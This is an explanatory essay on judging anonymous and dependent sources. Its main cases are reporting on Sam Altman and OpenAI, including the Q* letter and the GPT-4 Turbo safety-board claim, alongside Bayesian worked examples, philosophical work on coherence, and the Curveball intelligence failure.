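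To authenticate a document, a reporter can ask for the original file instead of a screenshot, compare its format with documents known to come from the same company, and check small facts that a forger would have had no reason to get right, such as who held a certain job on the date of a memo. People who received the memo can confirm that it is real without supplying a copy. AI companies publish long technical reports about their systems, which give forgers plenty of material to imitate, so a match in tone or vocabulary is very weak evidence that a document is real.

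Even a genuine record can be wrong. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow described a vote on OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. A director apparently wanted to vote against it, a lawyer in the meeting warned that this could attract too much scrutiny, and the official record listed an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account. Authenticating the record would prove only that the company recorded an abstention, which both sides already accept. Better evidence would be the director's own account, a message sent soon after the meeting, or the recollection of someone else who was there.

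### How The New Yorker investigated Sam Altman

That dispute comes from one of the longest investigations of an AI company. On April 6, 2026, *The New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?", by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had spent 18 months investigating why OpenAI's board fired Altman, the company's chief executive, in November 2023. He returned within days. They interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal memos, including those of OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, and about 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former senior OpenAI researcher who now runs Anthropic.

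Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the New Yorker writers' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said the memos contained no single smoking gun, and that if they had, the public would have heard about it long before.

This kind of claim is harder to check than a single event. The reporters had to establish many small incidents separately, then judge whether together they amounted to more than anyone would find by questioning 100 colleagues of any powerful executive. Farrow said he had never worked on a story where so many people raised the same complaint. He also said the deceptions people described ranged from the trivial to the serious. Colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player but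 turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke. Others alleged that he had misled directors and executives about safety testing requirements. The trivial stories help establish whether Altman has a habit of saying untrue things, but they can't show that he misled anybody about safety.

The documents strengthened the interviews because people had written them before the reporters began asking questions. In one of his notes, Amodei recorded that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told him he wanted "money and power". Brockman disputes this. The magazine presented the note alongside Brockman's own diary, which gave mixed evidence. In one entry he was happy not to get rich as long as nobody else did, and in another he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. The diary doesn't confirm that Brockman said the words in Amodei's note, but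 it is independent of Amodei and makes at least the "money" half more plausible.

Farrow told WNYC Studios that he and Marantz also spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, counting the final fact-check. He has said that the first closing meeting, where the magazine's staff debated every sentence, ran for nearly eight hours. Farrow told The Verge that he tended to leave out material, even if it was true, when Altman made a good argument that it was sensational. That was fair to Altman, but it means that the published article doesn't include everything the reporters believed they could prove.

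### Sources at rival companies

Many of the people with the most to say about Altman now compete or do business with him. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever left to start his own AI company. Microsoft executives, who gave the article some of its harshest quotations, were in dispute with OpenAI over a deal with Amazon that they thought conflicted with their own. Leaving out everyone with a stake would have excluded most people who had worked closely with Altman.

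Amodei wrote his notes while he still worked at OpenAI and before he had a company to promote, so they are less likely to reflect commercial rivalry than an interview in 2026 would be. They may still reflect a personal quarrel, since he was already in conflict with Altman when he wrote some of them.

Farrow and Marantz had more difficulty with rumours about Altman's private life, including allegations of sexual misconduct with minors. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he had received close to a dozen calls about such claims from rivals, investment firms and government officials. Intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them on Musk's payroll, circulated dossiers. Farrow heard prominent executives repeat the claims as common knowledge.

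The two reporters spent months on the allegations and found no evidence for them. Farrow told The Verge that the dossiers were "vaporous" once he examined the underlying claims. The reporters wrote that competitors were spreading the rumours, and checked this with people close to Musk, who had declined an interview. This was circular reporting, so a dozen callers counted as perhaps one or two independent sources, and possibly none.

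Farrow described the result differently in his two interviews. He told The Verge that it was not his job to say that something had come to nothing, only that he had found no corroboration. On WNYC Studios he went further, concluding from the search that the claim about minors appeared to be untrue. That conclusion seems reasonable, because well-funded opponents had every reason to hand over their best evidence, and it had no substance.

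The reporters' other sources may have felt a subtler pressure to go along with the prevailing opinion of Altman. Farrow told The Verge that people were wary of being quoted when the project began but were speaking openly by the end. He welcomed this, but in the same interview he said that people who had raised concerns about Altman in 2023 "folded like napkins" once Altman looked likely to return. If some of them changed their views to match the prevailing opinion then, some could have done so again when opinion turned against him. Notes and messages from before the firing are valuable partly because the people who wrote them couldn't have known which side would win.

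### What Altman, OpenAI and others disputed

Some of the disputes were more about what events meant than whether they happened. According to several interviews and records from the time, Brockman suggested in OpenAI's early years that the company could enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Critics inside the company were appalled, and some threatened to quit. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. The company thus accepted that the conversation took place, and readers must decide how serious an idea has to be before it counts against the people who discussed it.

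Altman also partly conceded the main charge. Farrow told The Verge that Altman attributed the complaints to a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict, admitted this had caused problems, and said he was moving past it or to some extent already had. One investor who had backed his return in 2023 thought he had not moved past it.

After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his firing. The firm gave its findings in an oral briefing, and OpenAI published only a statement of about 800 words. Farrow and Marantz asked Altman whether anyone had received the briefing apart from the two directors who oversaw the inquiry. He said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received it, but a person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie.

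Whether later directors received the briefing is a separate question from whether Altman lied. Each director could say firsthand whether they had received it. Farrow told The Verge that some board members were already saying the briefing should have happened, which suggests they hadn't received it. Whether Altman lied depends on what he believed when he answered. Farrow concluded that the statement appeared to be untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

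The sharpest public objection came from Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm that Altman ran before he moved to OpenAI full time. The article reported that Graham had told Y Combinator colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) collected Graham's replies on X. He recalled talking to a partner who said that he and others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Altman had told Graham that the partners were happy, so Graham replied that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us".

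Graham's version is much narrower, since it concerns one subject and leaves open the possibility that Altman didn't know. Graham added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake. The article based its wider account of Altman's departure on several founders and partners and on documents from the time, but it didn't specify which of them supported this quotation. The quotation deserves considerable weight if someone wrote the words down that day, but less if a colleague recalled them years later, because someone working from memory might add a phrase like "all the time." Graham was also relying on memory, and may have been describing a different conversation.

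Daring Fireball found it conspicuous that Graham had denied removing Altman without ever saying that Altman was honest. The omission is slight evidence at most, because Graham said he was answering false accounts of his own actions, and someone doing that has no particular reason to vouch for Altman's character.

Another quotation is attributed to Aaron Swartz, who died in 2013, before OpenAI existed, so nobody can check it with him. The article reported that Swartz, a programmer who had been in Y Combinator's first group with Altman, warned a friend that "Sam can never be trusted". Daring Fireball gave the warning significant weight because its author had known Swartz and had never heard of him lying. That is a good reason to think Swartz meant what he said, but it doesn't show whether the friend remembered it accurately after more than a decade, or what Swartz had seen that made him say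 it.

An Associated Press reporter would have had to leave out some of the article's most quoted lines. An unnamed board member called Altman "unconstrained by truth", and an unnamed Microsoft executive saw a small chance that people would remember him as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff. The agency doesn't accept opinions or forecasts like these from anonymous sources. *The New Yorker* had a reason to include them, because its article was about whether colleagues trusted Altman. Such quotations are good evidence of distrust but poor evidence that the distrust was deserved, and readers don't learn enough about the speakers to allow for their interests.

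### Reading the attribution

Readers don't see most of this checking, but they can infer some of it from how a story describes its sources. Willison worked through an article about OpenAI's board that *The New York Times* published days after the firing, to show how much readers can infer.

| Wording in the *Times* article | What it suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An email "viewed by The New York Times" | A source showed the email to a reporter | Whether the reporter saw the whole exchange or could check its origin |
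| "Three people who were on the call" | Three firsthand accounts that agreed | Whether the three had already discussed it with each other |
| "A person involved in the conversations" | One source, firsthand for at least part of them | Whether anyone else confirmed it |
| "Two people familiar with the board's deliberations" | The reporter believes both were well placed to know | Whether either was in the room, or both heard it from the same director |

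The word "familiar" deserves the most caution. Willison takes it to mean that the person probably heard about the event from those directly involved, which would make them a secondhand source. But reporters also use the word for people who were present, to make them harder to identify.

A named source can also seem to confirm more than they do. The *Times*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the researchers who later founded Anthropic had first tried to push Altman out of OpenAI. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the founders had negotiated their exit on mutually agreeable terms. Willison read this as partial confirmation of the report. The spokeswoman confirmed that they negotiated their departure, which nobody doubted, but she isn't quoted on whether they tried to remove Altman.

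Small changes in attribution matter when reporters retell their own work. The *New Yorker* article described a meeting at which Altman accused Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting against him, saying a senior executive had told him so. When the executive denied it, Altman reportedly denied having made the claim. The article attributed Altman's denial to "one person briefed on the exchange", which makes it secondhand. On WNYC Studios, Farrow attributed the account to someone who was there. Both descriptions could be right, since Dario Amodei attended and his notes also cover the meeting. Where they differ, the printed wording is safer to rely on because fact-checkers approved it.

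Readers can't reliably infer more than this from the wording. In another passage, the magazine attributed a claim to a single unnamed person mid-sentence, then put Altman's statement that he didn't recall the conversation in brackets. The reporters may have had extra corroboration they couldn't describe, or they may just have thought the sentence sounded best that way, and there is no convention that would let readers tell which.

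### The Q* letter

Careful newsrooms can follow their rules and still contradict each other. In November 2023, shortly after Altman returned to OpenAI, Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu of Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster, sources say*. Two people familiar with the matter had told them that, before the board fired Altman, several staff researchers wrote to it about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The story linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve math problems at a schoolchild's level. The sources described the letter as one of several factors in the board's decision.

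The reporters disclosed that they had not seen the letter, that its writers had not responded to them, and that they could not verify what Q* could do. One of their sources said that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in an internal message to staff. The company's spokesperson said that the message had only alerted employees to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

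The Verge soon published a contrary account. A person familiar with the matter told its reporter that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that the company's research progress had played no part in the firing.

Reuters had two sources and The Verge had one, but that difference is little help in deciding which account is right. Nobody outside the newsrooms knows whether the two Reuters sources had read the letter or only heard about it, and both may have heard about it from the same researcher. The Verge's source might have been a director, who would know what reached the board, or someone with an interest in playing the story down. Each newsroom presumably knew these things about its own sources but could not share them.

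The two reports also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because four separate claims are involved.

- **Q\* existed.** Altman later declined to comment to The Verge on "that unfortunate leak", which is hard to explain if there had been nothing to leak.
- **Researchers wrote a letter.** Reuters had two sources for this, and The Verge's source didn't exclude it, since staff could have written a letter that never reached the directors.
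- **The board received it.** Here the accounts contradict each other directly, and a copy with a delivery record would decide between them.
- **It contributed to the firing.** OpenAI's 2024 statement on the WilmerHale investigation said that the board's decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This favours The Verge, though it is the company's own summary of findings that the firm delivered orally.

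Other outlets around the world repeated the Reuters story within hours, usually crediting Reuters, but their accounts of the letter still relied on the same two people. Under Associated Press rules, a reporter who wants to use another organisation's anonymous material must first try to get it on the record or at least confirm it independently, and must credit the original if neither works.

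## How much does a second insider add?

The second Reuters source for the Q* letter may have added a lot of evidence or none, depending on how that person knew about it. The usual way to put rough numbers on the difference is Bayesian probability. It requires estimates of how likely the claim was to be true before anyone spoke, and of how likely the witness would be to make it if it were true and if it were false.

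### One report, then two

Suppose the reporter looking into Dana's company finds Lena, who attended the meeting where leadership approved the launch. Lena says they approved it before the test results were in. Before speaking to her, the reporter thought there was a 30 percent chance that this had happened, which is odds of 3 to 7.

Suppose also that Lena would say this with probability 0.8 if it happened, and with probability 0.2 if it didn't, because she might be confused or want to hurt the company. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio, so 3 to 7 becomes 12 to 7. As a probability, that is 12 / (12 + 7), or about 63 percent.

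Now Marcus, who was also at the meeting, says the same thing. If he is as reliable as Lena and his report is independent of hers, the reporter multiplies the odds by 4 again. They become 48 to 7, a probability of about 87 percent.

Marcus's and Lena's reports are independent if Marcus is no more likely to report the early approval when Lena does, both among cases where it happened and among cases where it didn't. Their reports can still tend to agree, because both witnesses are responding to the same event.

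But if Marcus missed the meeting and is only repeating what Lena told him, he would say the same thing whether or not she was right. His claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 63 percent. It would also stay there if ten more people repeated Lena's account.

### When Marcus may have copied Lena

Reporters often don't know whether a second source is independent. Let *c* be the chance that Marcus simply copied Lena, in which case he is certain to agree with her. Otherwise he reports independently, with the same probabilities as before. The likelihood ratio for his report is then:

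[*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2]

If there is an even chance that he copied her, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds from 12:7 to 18:7, a probability of 72 percent.

| Chance that Marcus copied Lena | Likelihood ratio of his report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 87% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 83% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 78% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 72% |
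| 75% | 1.2 | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | 63% |

The 72 percent is closer to 63 than to 87, even though copying and independence started out equally likely. Marcus would always agree with Lena if he were copying her, but only sometimes if he were reporting independently, so his agreement raises the chance that he copied her from 50 to about 63 percent.

If Marcus contradicts Lena, he can't have been copying her. His denial therefore counts in full, however likely copying seemed beforehand, and brings the reporter's estimate back to 30 percent. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, argued more generally that treating dependence as mere redundancy is a mistake. A colleague who has read Lena's account and still disputes it may be more useful than one who has never seen it, because they can say exactly where it is wrong.

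People seem to recognise when one report depends on another, but not to allow for it enough when they estimate probabilities. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case, each with two experts who agreed. In one of the cases, the second expert had read the first expert's report. Participants rated the second report as much more dependent in that case (46 on a scale of 100, against 11). But their estimates of the probability of a tumour or of guilt averaged 84 percent with dependent experts and 87 percent with independent ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Given the starting probability and error rates in the cases, Bayes' rule yields 89 percent for independent experts, so the participants' mistake was mainly in the dependent case.

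*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) found a similar gap with 465 participants and a story about a warehouse fire. Most people preferred to hear from a second investigator who hadn't seen the first one's report, but his report didn't change their minds more than one from an investigator who had. The design may partly explain this, since everyone read both possible second reports and had to imagine that they had read only one.

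### How colleagues come to tell the same story

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three ways sources can depend on each other: they may rely on the same evidence, confer, or share a background. All three are common among people who have worked together.

Former colleagues often stay in a group chat. If they spent months discussing the launch meeting there, Marcus may sincerely remember hearing a remark that he first read in a message from Lena. Although he was at the meeting, that part of his account comes from her. A reporter can ask each of them for notes or messages from before the discussion began.

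A whole team's account can come from one manager who has left the company. If five engineers all heard about the early approval from that manager, the reporter needs to find the manager rather than a sixth engineer.

Press reports can also contaminate memories. Someone who has read three articles about the meeting may fill gaps in their memory with details from those articles, and then become a source for a fourth. A claim about OpenAI's safety board and its GPT-4 Turbo model spread from account to account in much this way. The best questions for a source who comes forward late are about things that no article has mentioned.

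A lawyer who represents several employees may draft their statements in similar language. Matching phrases then reflect the lawyer's style, and the employees' memories may still be independent. The shared wording is therefore neither a reason to dismiss the statements as copies nor extra support for what they claim.

People who have never discussed an event can also make the same mistake if they share a background. Two safety researchers who are angry about a deadline might both hear "approved" and conclude that leadership had ignored their results. Someone from the sales team who was pleased about the launch would be a better second witness, being less likely to make the same error. Most of these pairs could satisfy a newsroom's two-source rule, but the second source would add much more in some pairs than in others.

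### Agreement on an odd detail

Suppose Lena and Marcus both say that leadership approved the launch early, and both name the same manager as the person who signed the form. Any of 20 managers could have signed, all equally likely. If the story is true, and anyone who reports it names the right manager, Marcus will match Lena with probability 0.8. If it is false and he is making up his account independently, he has a 0.2 chance of telling the story and a 1 in 20 chance of picking the same name, so he will match her with probability 0.01. The matching name raises the likelihood ratio for his report from 4 to 80, and the probability that the story is true rises to over 99 percent.

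A general complaint such as "the launch was rushed" gets no such boost, since any two unhappy employees might say it. A detail that is easy to guess doesn't get it either. If the chief executive signs half of all approvals, and half of all invented stories would name the chief executive, a match on that name has a likelihood ratio of only 8.

However, copying also produces agreement on odd details. A 10 percent chance that Marcus copied Lena lowers the ratio for the match on one of 20 managers from 80 to about 7.5, and the probability to 93 percent. Before treating a strange detail from two sources as strong evidence, a reporter should therefore find out whether they have talked to each other. If the detail turns out to be wrong, copying becomes the most likely explanation, because two people who remember an event independently will seldom make the same unusual mistake.

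*Testimony* (2003), by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, discusses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses inspires more confidence than a plausible one would. This reasoning can be sound when the oddity makes a false match less likely, as with the manager's name. But oddity alone doesn't help. If the probability of the early approval had started at 10 percent instead of 30, and the likelihood ratios had stayed at 4, two independent reports would have raised it to only 64 percent.

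### Does a consistent story have to be true?

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, because a false witness could have told so many other stories. He thought each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they needed none, as long as they were independent.

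*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a proof from 2002 that Lewis was right. A witness with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times doesn't change them. If 20 former employees would each have complained of a rushed launch whether or not there was one, their complaints leave the probability at 30 percent.

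*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) showed that such proofs don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details, an exception investigators can use. Suppose Lena and Marcus would each allege an early approval with probability 0.5 whether or not it happened, but would name the right one of the 20 managers if it did. Neither report alone changes the odds. But they are 20 times as likely to name the same manager if the story is true, so a match raises its probability from 30 to about 90 percent. The proof fails here because the reports also agree on who signed the form.

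Coherence is how well a set of claims fits together, which is roughly what journalists mean when they write that several accounts "paint a consistent picture". Philosophers have proposed many ways to measure it from the probabilities of the claims. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) separately proved that no such measure can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is also more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable in both cases.

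Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three claims. The first set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the second when they are more reliable. Since the claims haven't changed, no score based only on how well they fit together can rank the sets correctly in both cases. An investigator with two rival accounts of a boardroom dispute can't choose the one that fits together better without also asking how reliable its sources are.

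Adding an explanation can make a story more persuasive without any new evidence. Suppose one insider says the launch date moved forward, and another says a safety manager resigned that week. If someone adds that the manager resigned because of the new date, the story becomes more coherent but less likely to be true, since all three claims now have to be right. A third witness who had discussed the resignation with the manager could make the story more likely to be true, but a commentator's guess could not.

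Coherence can still be useful despite these proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations in which the more coherent set of claims was usually the more probable one, by almost every established measure of coherence. Critics dispute what the proofs should hold constant when they compare two sets of claims. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) re-examined the proofs' results using a model of coherence based on explanation. It is still reasonable to be encouraged when independent accounts fit together, and to worry when they don't.

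### The people who say nothing

Reporters' stories tend to count the people who were willing to talk, which can mislead readers when many others were in a position to know but stayed silent. Suppose 100 employees would have known about the early approval, and that each would speak publicly with probability 5 percent if it happened and 1 percent if it didn't. Each employee who speaks has a likelihood ratio of 5. Each silent employee has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes the odds until it is multiplied across many silent employees.

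If two people speak and the reporter ignores everyone else, the probability rises from 30 to 91 percent. If the reporter also counts the 98 who stayed silent, it falls to about 16 percent, because we would expect about five people to speak if the story were true and one if it were false, and two is closer to one. But if only five people had been in a position to know, two speakers and three silent colleagues would give 90 percent. The reporter therefore needs to know how many people could have seen the event, and stories rarely include that number.

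This calculation probably exaggerates the value of silence at an AI company. It assumes that the 98 decided separately, but a secrecy agreement or the fear of losing valuable shares could keep them all quiet. Their silence would then be more like one piece of weak evidence than 98. Silence has no value as evidence when people couldn't have seen the event, or when someone has attributed statements to them and nobody has contacted them to check, as with Jackie's three friends in the *Rolling Stone* story. A person who attended the meeting and tells the reporter that no early approval took place should count as a witness against the claim.

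### Curveball

The standard example of apparent corroboration is the intelligence that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed it had mobile laboratories for making them. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report on the failure, explains how the agencies came to rely on one man.

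He was an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who spoke to a foreign intelligence service. That service passed on his information but refused to let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, a branch of the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from him about the mobile laboratories. The branch did not try to check whether he was truthful, because it considered that the analysts' job.

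The October 2002 assessment attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. The three sources besides Curveball had each provided a single report. One later retracted his account. Another, who had links to an exile group called the Iraqi National Congress, had already been exposed as a fabricator. The Pentagon agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. The commission judged the remaining source problematic too.

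The hundred reports all came from one man, but they could easily have seemed like a hundred pieces of evidence. An analyst who started at a probability of 30 percent and gave each report a likelihood ratio of 4 would reach 96 percent by treating just three of them as independent, but only 63 percent by counting them all as a single report. The commission noticed a similar effect in the President's daily intelligence briefing, where frequent items on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

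Analysts also had what looked like physical corroboration, since some of the buildings Curveball described were where he said they were. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer objected that this showed only that Curveball had been to the site. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, because someone who had worked there would describe the buildings correctly whether or not they housed a weapons programme. The officer lost the argument to an analyst who cited the detail and technical accuracy of Curveball's reports.

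Evidence against Curveball had less effect. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to fool them. Inspectors searched for the laboratories for years without success, and a CIA memo described this as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. A failed search for hidden laboratories is weak evidence, but it is always at least slightly more likely if they don't exist, so it can only lower the probability that they do.

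Some senior officials didn't know how much depended on Curveball. When the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service heard over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, he wasn't very concerned at first because he assumed there were other sources. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005), Curveball also influenced assessments on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge.

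After the invasion, analysts finally interviewed the people he had named. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad during a fatal accident he said he had witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004.

Curveball and the other false source do not appear to have coordinated their stories. The CIA found no connection between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress, and suspected that he had lied to win permanent asylum. People who have never been in contact can give matching false accounts if they want similar things and know what their listeners hope to hear. An investigator who has ruled out copying should still ask whether the witnesses had the same reason to make the same false claim.

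*Case Study* also describes a clearer example of circular reporting. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. All three were based on forged documents. The CIA received copies but didn't examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, obtained the documents, it recognised the forgery at once. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Comparing the three reports could not have revealed the forgery, because they all came from the same source.

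### Numbers that nobody has measured

Nobody knows how often employees of AI companies make true or false claims about their employers, so Lena's 0.8 and 0.2 are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. If she and Marcus would each report an early approval with probability 0.6 when it happened and 0.3 when it didn't, two independent reports would raise the probability of an early approval to only 63 percent, the same as one report in the original example. The starting 30 percent is also a guess, and two careful readers could disagree about it by a factor of three.

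The arithmetic also assumes that Marcus either copies Lena completely or ignores her, whereas real colleagues pass a story back and forth, each changing it a little. Pilditch and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard Bayesian tools work well for a few sources but can't, in their current form, represent even a small network of people who talk to one another. A precise-looking probability for a claim that 30 former employees have discussed would therefore be misleading, even if we knew how reliable each of them was.

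The comparisons are more reliable than the percentages. As long as Marcus is more likely to report the early approval if it happened than if it didn't, his account adds more when he is known to be independent than when he may have copied Lena. In the example, learning that he copied her would lower the reporter's estimate from 72 percent to 63, and learning that he didn't would raise it to 87, so it is worth asking him how he knows and whether he has a calendar invitation or notes from the meeting.

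## Where did the claim about OpenAI's safety board and GPT-4 Turbo come from?

In 2023 Sam Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The DSB is a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviews certain models before release. It is separate from the board of directors, which fired Altman that November. Murati has testified that what Altman told her wasn't true.

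Journalists, former directors and lawyers have since repeated the claim many times, and almost every version traces back to Murati. At least one person retelling it went further and assumed that the model skipped the review.

### One exchange and its retellings

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati testified that, after speaking to Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She found that what Kwon and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB.

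Murati gave screenshots to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. Sutskever was already discussing Altman with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and sent it to the three as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

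IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) gives the length as roughly 70 pages, following *The New Yorker*. The larger figure includes Sutskever's material on Greg Brockman, so the two figures don't conflict.

| Date | Who made or repeated the claim | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Sutskever, in his memo | From Murati and her screenshots |
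| March 2025 | Keach Hagey, in *The Wall Street Journal*, and then in a biography of Altman | From sources who did not include Sutskever |
| 2025 | McCauley, in a deposition | From the screenshots |
| April 2026 | *The New Yorker* | From Sutskever's memos, among other material |
| May 2026 | Murati, in a recorded deposition played in court | Firsthand |

Murati is the only person in the table who took part in the exchange. Anyone else who repeats her account, however honest and careful, doesn't make it more likely to be true, just as Marcus added nothing if he was only repeating Lena.

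The screenshots are a partial exception. If they show messages that Kwon wrote, they are evidence from Kwon as well as Murati, written when nobody was preparing for a trial. Murati could not have changed Kwon's messages without forging them, but she chose which ones to pass on. That selection could still mislead, for example by leaving out a phone call that explains the messages.

Readers in 2023 could not tell how much the accusations depended on one person. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* (2025), a commentary on Hagey's article, the directors appear to have kept quiet about their reasons largely to protect Murati. That was a decent reason for secrecy, but it also hid the original source from anyone trying to count how many people were behind the accusations.

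### What Sutskever had not checked

Sutskever gave his deposition on October 1, 2025, in a lawsuit OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk had brought against Altman, OpenAI and others. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about the accusations in the memo. Sutskever said most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the memo and asked how he knew each of its claims.

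All the screenshots in the DSB section came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but in hindsight he hadn't known, because his information was secondhand.

Other parts of the memo rested on longer chains of hearsay. Sutskever wrote that Altman's former firm, Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and the claim had passed through at least three people by the time it reached the directors. Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, has denied removing Altman. Sutskever also wrote that Brockman had been "essentially fired"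 from the payments company Stripe. He had heard that from Murati too, and didn't check it with Brockman.

When Eddy asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him, and that he had fully believed Murati. He didn't cite secrecy, which was a possible excuse. He had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and any call to a colleague could have alerted Altman.

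The directors could have made the calls themselves. In the memo, Sutskever suggested people they might want to talk to, including the OpenAI researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. He called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

Eddy asked him whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, but he still thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

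Sutskever had interests on both sides. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the firing, and he believed the memo justified dismissal. By the time of the deposition he ran another AI company, but he still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, reported that Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion in November 2023. These interests matter much more when weighing his judgment of Altman's character than his claim that he asked Kwon, which Kwon could easily contradict.

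### Did GPT-4 Turbo skip the review?

Altman allegedly said that the model did not need a DSB review, and it is easy to infer from this that it did not get one. Mowshowitz made that inference in passing when he called the decision not to go through the DSB "not crazy" and objected only to the alleged lie about the lawyers.

Another episode may make the stronger version easier to believe. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. McCauley treated this and the GPT-4 Turbo exchange as separate incidents in her deposition, but a reader who half remembers both could easily combine them into a story about GPT-4 Turbo being released without review.

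Murati's testimony contradicts that story. Anyone who believes her about what Altman said needs a good reason to disbelieve her about what she did next, because she was directly involved in both. Her testimony doesn't show how thorough the review was or whether the DSB asked for changes, but the DSB's own records could.

| Version of the claim | Main evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati the lawyers had decided that the model did not need DSB review | Murati's sworn testimony; the screenshots | Yes, though mostly on one person's evidence |
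| Kwon told her something different | The same | Yes, with the same limit |
| Altman knew that what he said was false | An inference from the two accounts | Unproven |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped DSB review | An assumption in Mowshowitz's commentary | No, unless records show that Murati is wrong |

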